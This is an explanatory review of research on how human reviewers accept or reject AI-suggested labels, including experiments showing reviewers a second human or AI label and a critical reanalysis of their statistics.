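# Showing reviewers both a human and an AI label: fewer accepted errors, but fewer accepted correct suggestions

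## Reviewing one suggested label: the two possible errors and how often people make them

In AI-assisted labeling, an AI system proposes a category label for each item and a person decides whether to keep it. The items might be social media posts that a moderator checks for hate speech, passages in a doctor's notes, or figures in a company's environmental report. Organizations do this because checking a label usually takes less time than choosing one from scratch, and because they want a person to catch the system's mistakes. Many of the finished labels become training data for other AI systems, so a mistake the person misses can reappear in those systems' output. People who build datasets call this pre-annotation, and researchers who study doctors, judges or loan officers call much the same arrangement AI-assisted decision-making.

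In the simplest case, an AI suggests one label for an item and one person, the reviewer, gives the final label. Some organizations also show the reviewer a second label from another person or another AI, which changes how often reviewers accept a wrong suggestion and how often they reject a correct one.

Suppose the AI labels a post "hateful" and the only other option is "not hateful". The label is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

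| | AI label right | AI label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | Right final label | Wrong final label: over-reliance |
| **Reviewer rejects** | Wrong final label: under-reliance | Right final label |

Over a set of items, over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong labels that the reviewer accepts. Under-reliance is the share of the AI's right labels that the reviewer rejects. Correct acceptance is the share of the right labels that the reviewer accepts, so it equals one minus under-reliance. Each of these rates belongs to a single column of the table. Accuracy, the share of all items that end up with the right label, draws on both columns, and it therefore depends on how many items fall in each. If the AI is right on a share *p* of the items, the over-reliance rate is *o* and the under-reliance rate is *u*, then with two possible labels

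accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

In a hypothetical set of 100 posts, the AI labels 80 correctly. The reviewer accepts 72 of the 80 correct labels and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Correct acceptance is therefore 72/80, or 90%, under-reliance is 8/80, or 10%, and over-reliance is 12/20, or 60%. The final set has 80 correct labels, of which the reviewer kept 72 and corrected 8. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as the AI's alone, because the reviewer also replaced 8 correct labels with wrong ones.

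If the AI is right on only 50 of the 100 posts and the reviewer's two rates stay the same, the reviewer keeps 45 right labels and corrects 20 wrong ones. Accuracy is then 65%, fifteen points better than the AI alone. It is hard to judge a reviewer from accuracy without knowing how often the suggested labels were right. This matters for several of the experiments below, whose designers chose the AI's error rate.

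Over-reliance can fall because reviewers have better discrimination, meaning they are better at telling the AI's correct labels from its wrong ones. This can lower under-reliance too. Over-reliance also falls when reviewers adopt a stricter acceptance threshold, meaning they need to be more convinced before accepting any label, but under-reliance then rises. This can happen whatever their discrimination, so a fall in over-reliance alone is not enough to tell which change occurred.

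With two possible labels, rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one, but with three or more, the reviewer still has to find the right replacement. Suppose the posts in the first example had four possible labels, and the reviewer found the right one for 6 of the 8 wrong labels they rejected. Accuracy would drop from 80% to 78% with no change in over-reliance or under-reliance. In the formula, the second term has to be multiplied by the share of rejected errors that the reviewer corrects, here 6/8. Rejecting a correct label needs no such adjustment, because replacing the only right label produces an error however many alternatives there are.

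### Measures that need the reviewer's first answer

The two-by-two table doesn't show how the reviewer would have labeled the item without the AI. A reviewer who accepts a wrong label may have deferred to the AI, or may already have held the same mistaken view.

To separate these cases, many researchers borrow a procedure from the psychology of advice. A "judge" gives a first estimate, sees an advisor's opinion, and then gives a final answer (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of AI Reliance*). *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures based on this sequence. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of items the reviewer finally got right, out of those the reviewer first got wrong and the AI got right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share the reviewer still got right, out of those the reviewer first got right and the AI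 got wrong. Higher is better for both.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, set out the eight possible sequences and how each school of measurement classifies them. In simplified form:

| First answer | AI label | Final label | Without the first answer | With the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
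| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Lowers RAIR |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Raises RAIR |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Lowers RSR |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Raises RSR |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

The first row needs care when there are more than two labels, because a reviewer can reject the AI's wrong label and choose a different wrong one. The reviewer has then made an error, but did not make it by relying on the AI.

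The two approaches can give very different results for the same 100 posts. Suppose the reviewer, working alone, would have been right on 56 of the 80 posts that the AI labels correctly and on 12 of the 20 that it labels wrongly. After seeing the suggestions, the reviewer switches to the right answer on 16 of the 24 posts where only the AI was right, so RAIR is 67%. The reviewer keeps the right answer on 8 of the 12 posts where only the reviewer was right, so RSR is also 67%. The final labels are the same as before, and over-reliance is still 60%. But of the 12 wrong labels that the reviewer accepted, 8 match the reviewer's own first answer and only 4 come from a change of mind. The AI's suggestions raised this reviewer's accuracy from 68% to 80%.

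*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures to items where the person and the AI initially disagreed, because a match between them may be a coincidence. That is sensible for measuring how much influence the AI has. Over-reliance instead counts all 12 mistakes, which matters to someone who will train a model on the finished labels, since the 8 shared mistakes are in the dataset along with the other 4.

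RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated in a study that shows the AI's label at once, because without the reviewer's unaided answer nobody can tell which row of the table an item belongs to. Raees and Papangelis counted 20 studies that asked for a first answer and 4 that showed the advice from the start, with some papers doing both. Most practical labeling tools also show the suggestion from the start. Asking for an unaided label first would lose much of the time the suggestion was supposed to save. A separate control group without suggestions can show how accurate people are on average when they work alone, but not which errors a given reviewer would have made anyway.

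Two cruder measures are also common. The agreement fraction is the share of final labels that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements on which the reviewer moves to the AI's answer. Neither accounts for whether the AI was right. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. A person who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half.

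Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. A study that measures only over-reliance can show that reviewers caught more errors, but not whether they also rejected correct labels.

### Anchoring on a single suggestion

People who see a proposed answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. According to *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a reviewer who sees a suggested label starts by deciding whether it is correct and considers the other labels only if it seems wrong, while a reviewer without a suggestion has to compare the labels from the start.

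To detect anchoring, a study has to compare people who see a suggestion with people who don't. Wilson, Sim and colleagues ran a résumé-screening experiment in which 528 people evaluated candidates for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI models with race-based preferences. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants' choices showed little bias when they had no suggestions. With a severely biased AI, they followed its picks around 90% of the time. The task has no answer key, which measuring over-reliance would require, but the control group makes it difficult to argue that participants simply shared the AI's preferences.

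When most suggestions are right, the same tendency to accept them improves the labels. Beck, Lee and colleagues asked 21 social science students to sort German tweets about pandemic measures into four categories. Seven students saw no suggestions and reached 71% accuracy on test tweets labeled by experts. Seven saw suggestions from a fixed model and reached 91%. The other seven saw suggestions from a model that kept learning from each student's own labels, and they reached 83%. Both groups with suggestions would have done somewhat better by accepting all of them, since the suggestions on the test tweets matched the expert labels 97% of the time for the fixed model and 94% for the updating one.

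The model's accuracy on those test tweets was inflated because they came from the same 200 expert-labeled tweets that the researchers had used to train it. On tweets held back from training, its accuracy was 68%. Students accepted between 68% and 73% of the suggestions across both rounds of the study, with no sign that they grew more compliant. This is some evidence that they kept judging for themselves, though a steady acceptance rate is not evidence that they accepted the right suggestions. The researchers also removed one student, who had spent less than a second on the average tweet and accepted nearly every label. That was reasonable for building a dataset, but it excludes the kind of reviewer one would worry about when estimating how people treat suggestions.

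### Clinicians in 2021

An older experiment with medical experts produced some of the most favorable figures. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, recruited 18 people with at least two years of medical school and clinical experience, and had them mark medical concepts in hospital notes and label each one from a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. In the second stage, the software had already marked and labeled many phrases, and the clinician could accept each label with one click, change it or delete it. The software produced these suggestions by matching the text against the vocabulary's lists of synonyms, and about 85% of its labels were right.

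Clinicians accepted suggestions with a correct phrase and a correct label more than 99% of the time, so under-reliance was below 1%. When the phrase was correct but the label was wrong, the median clinician accepted the suggestion unmodified 17% of the time, which is the over-reliance rate. Out of every 100 suggested labels, 15 were wrong, and the typical clinician accepted two or three of those.

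Most clinicians accepted between 10% and 20% of the wrong labels, but one accepted 8% and another 58%. Skill did not explain these two extremes, since the clinician who accepted 8% had performed below their group's average in the first stage and the one who accepted 58% had performed above it. Many of the wrong labels that clinicians accepted had plausible names. For a patient with a persistent cough, for example, the software suggested "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, and ten people accepted it. Some clinicians also saw a flag marking each suggestion as high or low confidence, but it made no noticeable difference to how often they changed the wrong ones.

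Suggestions also made clinicians worse at finding the phrases that the software had not marked, a harm that counts of accepted and rejected labels do not show. Clinicians who worked with suggestions found a median of 58% of these phrases, compared with 74% for those who worked without them. Yet in exit surveys they all said that the suggestions had made the unmarked phrases easier to find.

The 17% figure may not apply in other settings. Levy and colleagues caution that results may differ when people choose between only two labels, since a vocabulary of 400,000 concepts reminds users that the software might have missed a better one. The task also had no consequences for patients, so the clinicians may have been less careful than they would be at work.

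### The emissions experiment of 2025

The largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), had less reassuring results. It recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. (Its lead author, Jacob Beck, is not the Tilman Beck who led the study of German tweets.) Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports and checked a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each. For example, the screen might say that the AI had found a company's "Scope 3" emissions for 2020 to be 533, and ask whether this was correct. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions such as business travel. Experts had already established the right answers.

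No AI was at work during the experiment. The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand, modeling the errors on ones that language models had made with similar reports. This gave them control over which suggestions were wrong and where in the sequence they came. They randomly varied three things:

- Whether a participant who flagged a suggestion as wrong also had to type in the correct value.
- Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong.
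- Whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a base payment of £1.95.

Every participant then saw the same seven additional tables in random order, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a right one. The researchers computed their measures from these seven only. They call accepting a wrong suggestion "undercorrection" (over-reliance) and flagging a right one "overcorrection" (under-reliance). Flagging a wrong suggestion counted as a success whatever value the participant then entered. The experiment therefore treats the task as a choice between accepting and flagging, although people who correctly flag a suggestion can still fail to find the right number.

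How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of misspelled values, such as those with confused digits, and about 77% of values from the wrong year or scope, which a careful look at the table would reveal. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules, which appeared at the bottom of every screen.

If each of the four kinds of error (misspelling, wrong year, wrong scope, broken rule) accounts for one of the four wrong suggestions, these figures imply that participants accepted roughly 33% of the wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy was around 67%, which implies that they also rejected about a third of the correct ones. There were only three correct suggestions, and much of this under-reliance probably comes from one of them, in a table from the technology company BlackBerry. Recognizing that the suggested value was correct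 required knowing two different ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants handled it properly.

Asking people to supply the correct value made them flag fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong labels and rejected fewer right ones. A looser threshold for acceptance would produce this pattern, and the extra typing may have loosened it by making rejection less attractive. Without adjustment, participants who had to supply corrections were slightly more accurate (68% against 66%), and accuracy was unchanged in a regression that adjusted for their characteristics and the time they took. Four of the scored suggestions were wrong and three were right, so for unadjusted accuracy to rise, the rate of rejecting right labels must have fallen by more than four-thirds of the rise in the rate of accepting wrong ones. The accuracy figures don't support the abstract of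 *Bias in the Loop*, which presents the drop in flagging as a harmful loss of engagement.

Participants whose first three suggestions were all wrong went on to perform about as well as those whose first three were all correct, although the researchers had expected first impressions to last. The bonus had no measurable effect either. It may have been too small, or participants may already have been doing their best on a task that was difficult for them.

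Attitudes toward AI mattered more. One week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with less favorable attitudes flagged more suggestions, accepting fewer wrong ones but rejecting more correct ones, and were more accurate overall. The link between attitudes and accuracy held after controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Participants who had not taken the survey behaved like the respondents with more favorable attitudes, so reviewers an organization hires online may be closer to the less accurate end of the range.

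Beck and colleagues conclude that skeptical reviewers detect errors more reliably. That is true of these seven tables, but the design favored skeptics because more than half of the suggestions were wrong. If a reviewer became more suspicious without getting better at spotting errors, and rejected an extra 10% of the right labels and an extra 10% of the wrong ones, accuracy in this experiment would rise by a little over one percentage point. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, it would fall by eight points. The results on attitudes are therefore consistent with skeptics having a stricter threshold for accepting suggestions, and don't show whether they are also better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The same uncertainty applies to time spent on the task, since slower participants caught more errors but also flagged more right values.

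The study had no group that worked without suggestions, which Beck and colleagues list as a limitation. The experiment therefore can't show whether reviewers accepted wrong figures because the suggestions anchored them or because the task was hard. In the 69% of cases where reviewers missed a broken reporting rule, they might well have copied the same wrong figure from the table without a suggestion.

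Reviewers missed errors even more often in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of input. Participants overrode wrong advice in only 40.0% of cases, and in 37.7% when a written explanation was added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If every failure to override counts as acceptance, the over-reliance rate was around 60%, more than three times that of the median clinician in 2021.

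That gap doesn't show a trend, because the people, the tasks and the quality of the suggestions all differed. Even within the emissions experiment, reviewers missed between 18% and 69% of errors, depending on the kind of error. Measuring the effect of a second label requires a comparison group that reviews the same items with the suggested label alone.

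## Experiments that put a second label beside the AI's

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports experiments in which everyone saw an AI's label for each item. Some participants also saw a second label beside it, while a comparison group saw only the AI's. In the first two experiments the second label appeared on every item, and in the third participants had to ask for it.

The idea comes from research on advice, where a second adviser often improves the final decision, especially if the two advisers formed their opinions independently. Lu and colleagues thought the effect might differ when one adviser is an AI. People might regard the AI as the greater authority and ignore another person's label, which would leave over-reliance and under-reliance unchanged. They might look harder at an item whenever the two labels differed, which could reduce both. Or they might trust the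 AI more or less depending on how often the two labels matched. A second label that often disagreed would then make them reject more of the AI's labels, correct or not.

### The task and the second labels

Participants sorted 20 IMDB film reviews, each 280 to 300 words long, into positive and negative. The right answer came from the star rating the review's writer had given the film. Four or less out of ten counted as negative and seven or more as positive, and the dataset leaves out reviews with ratings in between.

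The suggested labels came from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, which Lu and colleagues trained further on 5,000 film reviews. It correctly labeled 77.6% of 500 other reviews and 15 of the 20 in the experiment. They deliberately avoided a very accurate model because measuring over-reliance requires items that the AI gets wrong.

To obtain second labels, they first paid 34 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to label the same 20 film reviews without seeing the AI's labels. These workers were right 64% of the time on average. Lu and colleagues then calculated each worker's agreement level, meaning how often that person had given the same label as the AI, and picked three sets of three workers:

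- The high-agreement set, the three who matched the AI most often, had an average agreement level of 77%.
- The medium-agreement set had an average of 50%.
- The low-agreement set, the three who matched it least often, had an average of 30%.

A coin toss would match the AI about half the time, so the low-agreement workers disagreed with it more often than chance. An organization that asked a random colleague for a second label would rarely get someone who disagreed with the AI that often.

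Experiment 1 had 428 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had passed an attention check. Lu and colleagues divided them at random into four groups. The control group saw only the AI's label. Each of the other groups was assigned one of the three sets and, for every film review, also saw the label from one of that set's three workers, chosen at random. In an example from the paper, the writer argues for much of the film review that the events after a car accident are a dream. The AI's label is positive and the other worker's is negative.

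Participants then chose a final label and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. They earned $1.20, plus five cents for every right answer if they got more than 65% right.

Participants didn't give an unaided answer first, so Lu and colleagues can't tell whether someone who accepted a wrong label would have made the same mistake alone. But because they assigned people to groups at random, they can attribute a difference in over-reliance between the groups to the second label.

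### What changed when people saw a second label

All three groups that saw second labels accepted fewer of the AI's wrong labels than the control group did, and also fewer of its correct ones. Both effects were larger when the second labels disagreed with the AI more often.

| Second labels' agreement with the AI | Over-reliance, against control | Under-reliance, against control |
|---|---|---|
| High (77%) | 12 points lower (*d* = 0.26) | 6 points higher (*d* = 0.14) |
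| Medium (51%) | about 14 points lower (*d* = 0.31) | about 7.5 points higher (*d* = 0.17) |
| Low (30%) | about 20 points lower (*d* = 0.44) | about 10 points higher (*d* = 0.22) |

Here *d* is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. All six differences were statistically significant by the test that Lu and colleagues used, meaning chance alone would rarely produce differences so large. The values marked "about" are converted from *d*.

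For the high-agreement group, Lu and colleagues report that over-reliance fell by 11.97% and under-reliance rose by 6.10%. These figures fit the effect sizes only if they are percentage points rather than proportional changes. If under-reliance had risen by 6.10% of its original level, a *d* of 0.14 would mean that the control group had rejected more than four-fifths of the AI's correct labels. If both changes are in percentage points, the share of all AI labels that people accepted fell by about 7.6 points, which matches the *d* of 0.17 reported for overall acceptance.

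By the same rough arithmetic, people in the control group accepted around three-quarters of the AI's wrong labels and not many more of its right ones, so they were poor at telling the two apart. If second labels had only made people stricter, the two acceptance rates should have fallen by similar amounts, since they started close together. The rate for wrong labels fell twice as much, so the second labels may have helped people a little in telling wrong from right.

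Accuracy, which Lu and colleagues call "appropriate reliance", did not differ significantly between the four groups. Compared with the control group, the average person in the high-agreement group accepted about 0.6 fewer of the five wrong labels and about 0.9 fewer of the fifteen right ones. That is a net loss of about a third of a correct decision per 20 labels, or 1.6 percentage points. The experiment was too small to distinguish a loss of this size from a small gain. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference was around three points, even on the generous assumption that all the decisions were independent.

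Second labels also slowed some people down. The medium- and low-agreement groups spent longer on each item than the control group (*d* = 0.17 and 0.15). They also spent longer than the high-agreement group, which was not significantly slower than the control group. The extra time seems to come from disagreement between the labels more than from reading an extra label. These comparisons exclude the slowest 5% of decisions, as Lu and colleagues had preregistered.

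The results for confidence are harder to interpret. Among people who chose the right label, those in the low-agreement group were more confident than those in the control group (*d* = 1.08) and the high-agreement group (*d* = 1.64). These values are much larger than the effects on acceptance, but they are on a different scale because Lu and colleagues averaged the confidence ratings for each film review before comparing the groups. Averages vary much less than individual answers, so even a modest difference in confidence produces a large *d*. When the final label was wrong, confidence did not differ significantly between any two groups.

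The paper concludes that second labels increase people's confidence in their correct decisions, but the reported differences concern only the low-agreement group. Selection could explain these differences. Many of that group's second labels contradicted the AI, so the people who still chose the right answer may have been the ones who were surest of it. Averaging by item ensures that the groups' ratings cover the same film reviews, but the kind of person who got each review right could still differ between groups.

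### Does it matter who the second label comes from?

Earlier research had found that people sometimes give less weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person, and sometimes more. Experiment 2 tested whether this affects second labels. Lu and colleagues recruited 516 new participants and gave them the same 20 film reviews with the same AI's labels. A control group again saw no second label. The other four groups differed in two ways:

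- The second labels came from either the high-agreement or the low-agreement workers.
- The instructions attributed them either to another crowd worker or to a second AI model, trained with a different algorithm.

The second labels came from the same pilot workers in every group, even when they were said to come from a second AI, so any effect of the stated source would have come from the description alone.

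The next table shows how each group compared with the control group.

| Second label | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement, described as human | Lower | Higher | No significant change |
| High agreement, described as AI | No significant change | Higher | Lower |
| Low agreement, described as human | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Low agreement, described as AI | Lower | Higher | No significant change |

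Among the four groups that saw second labels, lower agreement again meant less over-reliance (*p* = 0.002) and more under-reliance (*p* = 0.038). The stated source had no significant effect on over-reliance, under-reliance, overall acceptance or accuracy.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the effect of the source depended on the agreement level, and found no sign that it did. Of the two high-agreement groups, only the one that believed it was seeing a human's labels had significantly lower over-reliance, but two nearly identical results can fall on either side of the cut-off for significance. The two groups with significant losses in accuracy differed in both agreement level and stated source, so the simplest explanation is that all four groups lost a little accuracy and chance determined which two losses were significant.

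The experiment could have missed a moderate difference between human and AI sources. If the five groups were equal in size and stable differences between people accounted for a fifth of the variation in their decisions, the margin of error on the effect of the source would be four to five points for under-reliance and five to six for over-reliance. In Experiment 1, adding a high-agreement second label had raised under-reliance by only six points. The data make a large effect of the source unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one that would matter over thousands of items.

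Participants may also have paid little attention to what the instructions said about the source, especially if they were working quickly. Lu and colleagues confirmed that the high- and low-agreement groups saw different amounts of disagreement, but this check does not show whether people noticed or believed the description.

Lu and colleagues suggest that an organization could use another AI for second labels when no person is available. They also point out that a real second AI might agree with the first on different items than a person would, even if it agreed just as often overall. Two models with similar training data may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second AI would confirm many wrong labels that a person would have questioned. Experiment 2 can't test this because it kept the labels the same and changed only their description.

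### Five wrong labels

All the evidence about over-reliance in both experiments comes from the same five film reviews. With 944 participants, Lu and colleagues could measure fairly precisely how people treated the AI's labels for those five. But reviewers in the emissions experiment caught some kinds of error far more often than others, so five other film reviews might have given a different result. Experiment 2 usefully repeated Experiment 1 with new people, but it couldn't test this because it used the same items.

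Only three workers supplied the second labels for each agreement level, so each level had just fifteen separate human judgments of the wrongly labeled items. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the workers who agreed with the AI more often were also more accurate, so the experiments can't separate the effect of more agreement from the effect of better second labels.

Because so few of the AI's labels were wrong, the definition of "wrong" also matters. The study treats the writer's star rating as the right answer, and a person can give a film seven stars and still write mostly about its faults. Lu and colleagues argue that leaving out the middling ratings makes this unlikely to cause problems, which is probably true across thousands of film reviews. But if just one of the five labels counted as wrong was defensible, a fifth of the acceptances counted as over-reliance were reasonable decisions.

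### Treating every decision as independent

The significance tests for acceptance treat each decision as if it came from a different person. Experiment 1 had 428 participants, but its test for over-reliance counts 2,140 decisions, five from each. Someone who tends to accept the AI's labels will probably accept the next one too, so five decisions from one person carry less information than one decision from each of five people.

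How much this matters depends on how consistent people are. Each person contributes 15 decisions to the test of under-reliance. If we again assume that stable differences between people account for a fifth of the variation, the standard correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (15 − 1) × 0.2 = 3.8. A person's 15 decisions then count as about four independent ones.

For the rise in under-reliance in the high-agreement group, Lu and colleagues report a *p*-value below 0.001, meaning that if the second label had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. With the correction, and assuming equal group sizes, the *p*-value would be about 0.04. Adjusting for their comparison of several groups would raise it above 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The fall in over-reliance in that group would remain significant,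 because it is larger and each person made only five of the relevant decisions. The larger changes in the low-agreement group would also remain significant.

So the evidence for the benefit is stronger than the evidence for the cost when the second label mostly agrees with the AI, although in both experiments every group shown second labels had higher under-reliance than its control group. The paper's item-by-item regressions do account for differences between people and between items, and in Experiment 1 they also show that people accepted fewer of the AI's labels when the second label disagreed.

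The number of decisions reported for accuracy in Experiment 2 doesn't match 516 people labeling 20 film reviews, probably because two digits were swapped. The test statistics for over-reliance and under-reliance in that experiment are also identical, at 8.19, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Neither changes the overall findings, but the exact values from Experiment 2 are less trustworthy than those from Experiment 1.

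### Three minutes for 20 film reviews

The most serious weakness is how little time participants spent. The median participant took 176 seconds to finish Experiment 1 and 206 seconds to finish Experiment 2. The 20 film reviews contained between 5,600 and 6,000 words. To read them all in 176 seconds, a person would need to read at least 1,900 words a minute, and most adults read about 250.

The 176 seconds is unlikely to be a misprint, because Lu and colleagues give the median hourly pay as $24.50, which matches $1.20 for 176 seconds. They also estimate that people spent about 5 to 8 seconds on each film review, enough time to read the first 20 to 35 words.

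The bonus gave people little reason to read more. Anyone who accepted all of the AI's labels would have been right on 15 of the 20 and earned 75 cents on top of the base payment. Reading everything carefully would have taken about 20 more minutes and added at most 25 cents. A better bonus might not have solved the problem, since Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect of financial incentives in the emissions experiment.

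Most participants must therefore have chosen their labels after only glancing at the text. This would explain why the control group was so poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Someone who has barely read an item has little evidence beyond the labels on the screen, so a second label that contradicts the first is a sensible reason to doubt it. Someone who had read the film review would have other evidence to weigh. A second label might affect them less, or send them back to a passage they had misread.

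Lu and colleagues argue that the speed is realistic because people who label data for a living also work fast. That may be true of low-paid work on large datasets, which makes the experiments more relevant to that kind of labeling than to the work of a moderator or doctor who examines each case. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that people would probably take more time, and think more analytically, if the stakes were high.

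### IBM's studies of labeling

An earlier IBM study shows that people can treat suggestions differently when the items are short enough to read. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021) asked 54 experienced Mechanical Turk workers to sort customers' questions to a phone company into 21 categories. For example, a question about why calls dropped on the drive to work belonged under "Network Complaints". Participants practiced on 21 questions with feedback and then labeled 79 more without it. One group worked without AI suggestions. Two others saw the AI's five most probable labels, ranked by confidence, and could open the full list if none seemed right.

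People working alone were right 72% of the time, compared with 79% for those with a weak AI and 78% for those with a stronger one. The weak AI's top label was right for only 44% of the questions, and the stronger AI's for 59%. When the top label was wrong, people accepted it in 11% of cases with the weak AI and 26% with the stronger one. Desmond and colleagues suggest that the weak AI made people more suspicious because it was often confident and wrong.

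Overall, people agreed with the top labels 45% of the time for the weak AI and 64% for the stronger one, which implies that they accepted about nine in ten of the right labels from either. They told right labels from wrong ones far better than people did in the film-review experiments. The participants at IBM spent about nine seconds on a short question, slightly more than Lu and colleagues' estimate for a text of almost 300 words. The comparison is loose, because the practice round and the choice of 21 labels may also have helped. Desmond and colleagues did not test a second label, but when people already reject 89% of the wrong suggestions, it could prevent few further errors and would put many correct acceptances at risk.

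Another IBM study, *Reliance and Automation for Human-AI Collaborative Data Labeling Conflict Resolution* (2022), showed each reviewer labels from both people and an AI. It concerns a later stage of the work, when several people have labeled the same item and someone has to settle their disagreements. Many companies label data this way, and a common shortcut is to accept the majority's label. That label is often correct, and the researchers wanted to know whether an AI could help people find the cases where it was wrong.

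They gave 144 Mechanical Turk workers a system that could resolve whole groups of these conflicts automatically, and studied when the workers relied on the automation and on the information from the labelers and the AI. Automation increased the workers' accuracy relative to the time they spent. The workers used it about as much when it followed the labelers' choices as when it followed the AI's, which is broadly consistent with the small role of the stated source in Experiment 2. However, these workers chose whether to automate a group of decisions, whereas Lu and colleagues measured whether people accepted each label.

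The study's abstract also states that providing both the labelers' and the AI's labels "may reduce inappropriate reliance on automation". Inappropriate reliance can mean accepting wrong labels, rejecting right ones, or both. The total could therefore fall just because people accept fewer wrong labels, which Lu and colleagues also observed. Such a fall would not show that providing both labels avoids the rise in under-reliance.

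## How agreement and disagreement between the labels change the decision

A second label could reduce over-reliance in two ways. It could draw attention to the item, because a reviewer who sees that the two labels differ might reread the text and find the AI's mistake. This would improve discrimination between correct and incorrect AI labels. The second label could also lower trust in the AI. A reviewer who has seen another source contradict the AI several times might decide that the AI isn't very good and apply a stricter threshold for accepting all its labels, including the correct ones.

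### Measuring discrimination and the threshold separately

Psychologists use signal detection theory, borrowed from radar engineering, to measure how well people tell signal from noise separately from how readily they say yes. A radar operator has to decide whether a faint blip is an aircraft or noise. An operator who reports every blip will never miss an aircraft but will raise many false alarms, so the share of aircraft they report is a poor measure of their skill unless we also know how often they report noise. In label review, correct acceptance corresponds to reporting an aircraft, and over-reliance corresponds to raising a false alarm.

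Suppose we score how convinced a reviewer is that each suggested label is right. Wrong labels score 0 on average and right labels score 1. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups overlap. A reviewer who accepts every label that scores above 0 will accept 84% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones.

If this reviewer starts to distrust the AI, they might accept only labels that score above 0.5. They then accept 69% of the right labels and 31% of the wrong ones. If they pay more attention instead, the average scores of right and wrong labels move further apart, say to 1.25 and −0.25. With the threshold still at 0, they accept 89% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones.

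| | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance | Discrimination (*d*′) | Threshold (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Distrust only | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Attention only | 89% | 40% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 |

The usual measure of discrimination is *d*′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Researchers can't observe how convinced a reviewer feels, but they can calculate *d*′ from the two acceptance rates:

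*d*′ = *z*(correct acceptance) − *z*(over-reliance).

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The threshold measure is *c* = −½ [*z*(correct acceptance) + *z*(over-reliance)]. It gives the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two averages. A higher value means a stricter reviewer.

In this example, distrust alone lowers correct acceptance by 15 points and over-reliance by 19. So when over-reliance falls more than correct acceptance, as it did in the high-agreement group of the first film-review experiment (12 points against 6), that is only weak evidence that people got better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

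Items on which the two labels agree offer a better test. Reviewers who distrust the AI should accept fewer of its labels even on these items, whether the labels are right or wrong, and fewer still if they have seen many conflicts on other items. Reviewers who have become more attentive overall should accept fewer wrong labels on these items but no fewer right ones. If reviewers look harder only when the labels conflict, a conflict should make them reject wrong labels much more readily than right ones.

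### Experiment 1, item by item

Lu and colleagues analyzed individual film reviews with two logistic regressions, one for the fifteen that the AI labeled correctly and one for the five it got wrong. Each estimates how likely people were to accept the AI's label, depending on whether the second label matched it and which set of workers supplied the second label.

The results are in log-odds, where a value of *L* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^(−*L*)). For people who saw no second label, the estimate for right labels was 1.93, or 87%. A contradiction from a high-agreement worker lowered it by 1.21, to 0.72, or 67%. The table below converts all the estimates to probabilities. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from people who saw no second label.

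| Second label | Accept the AI's label when it is right | Accept it when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| High-agreement worker agrees | 83% | 71%† |
| Medium-agreement worker agrees | 84% | 64%† |
| Low-agreement worker agrees | 83% | 66%† |
| High-agreement worker disagrees | 67%† | 55%† |
| Medium-agreement worker disagrees | 72%† | 59%† |
| Low-agreement worker disagrees | 73%† | 49%† |

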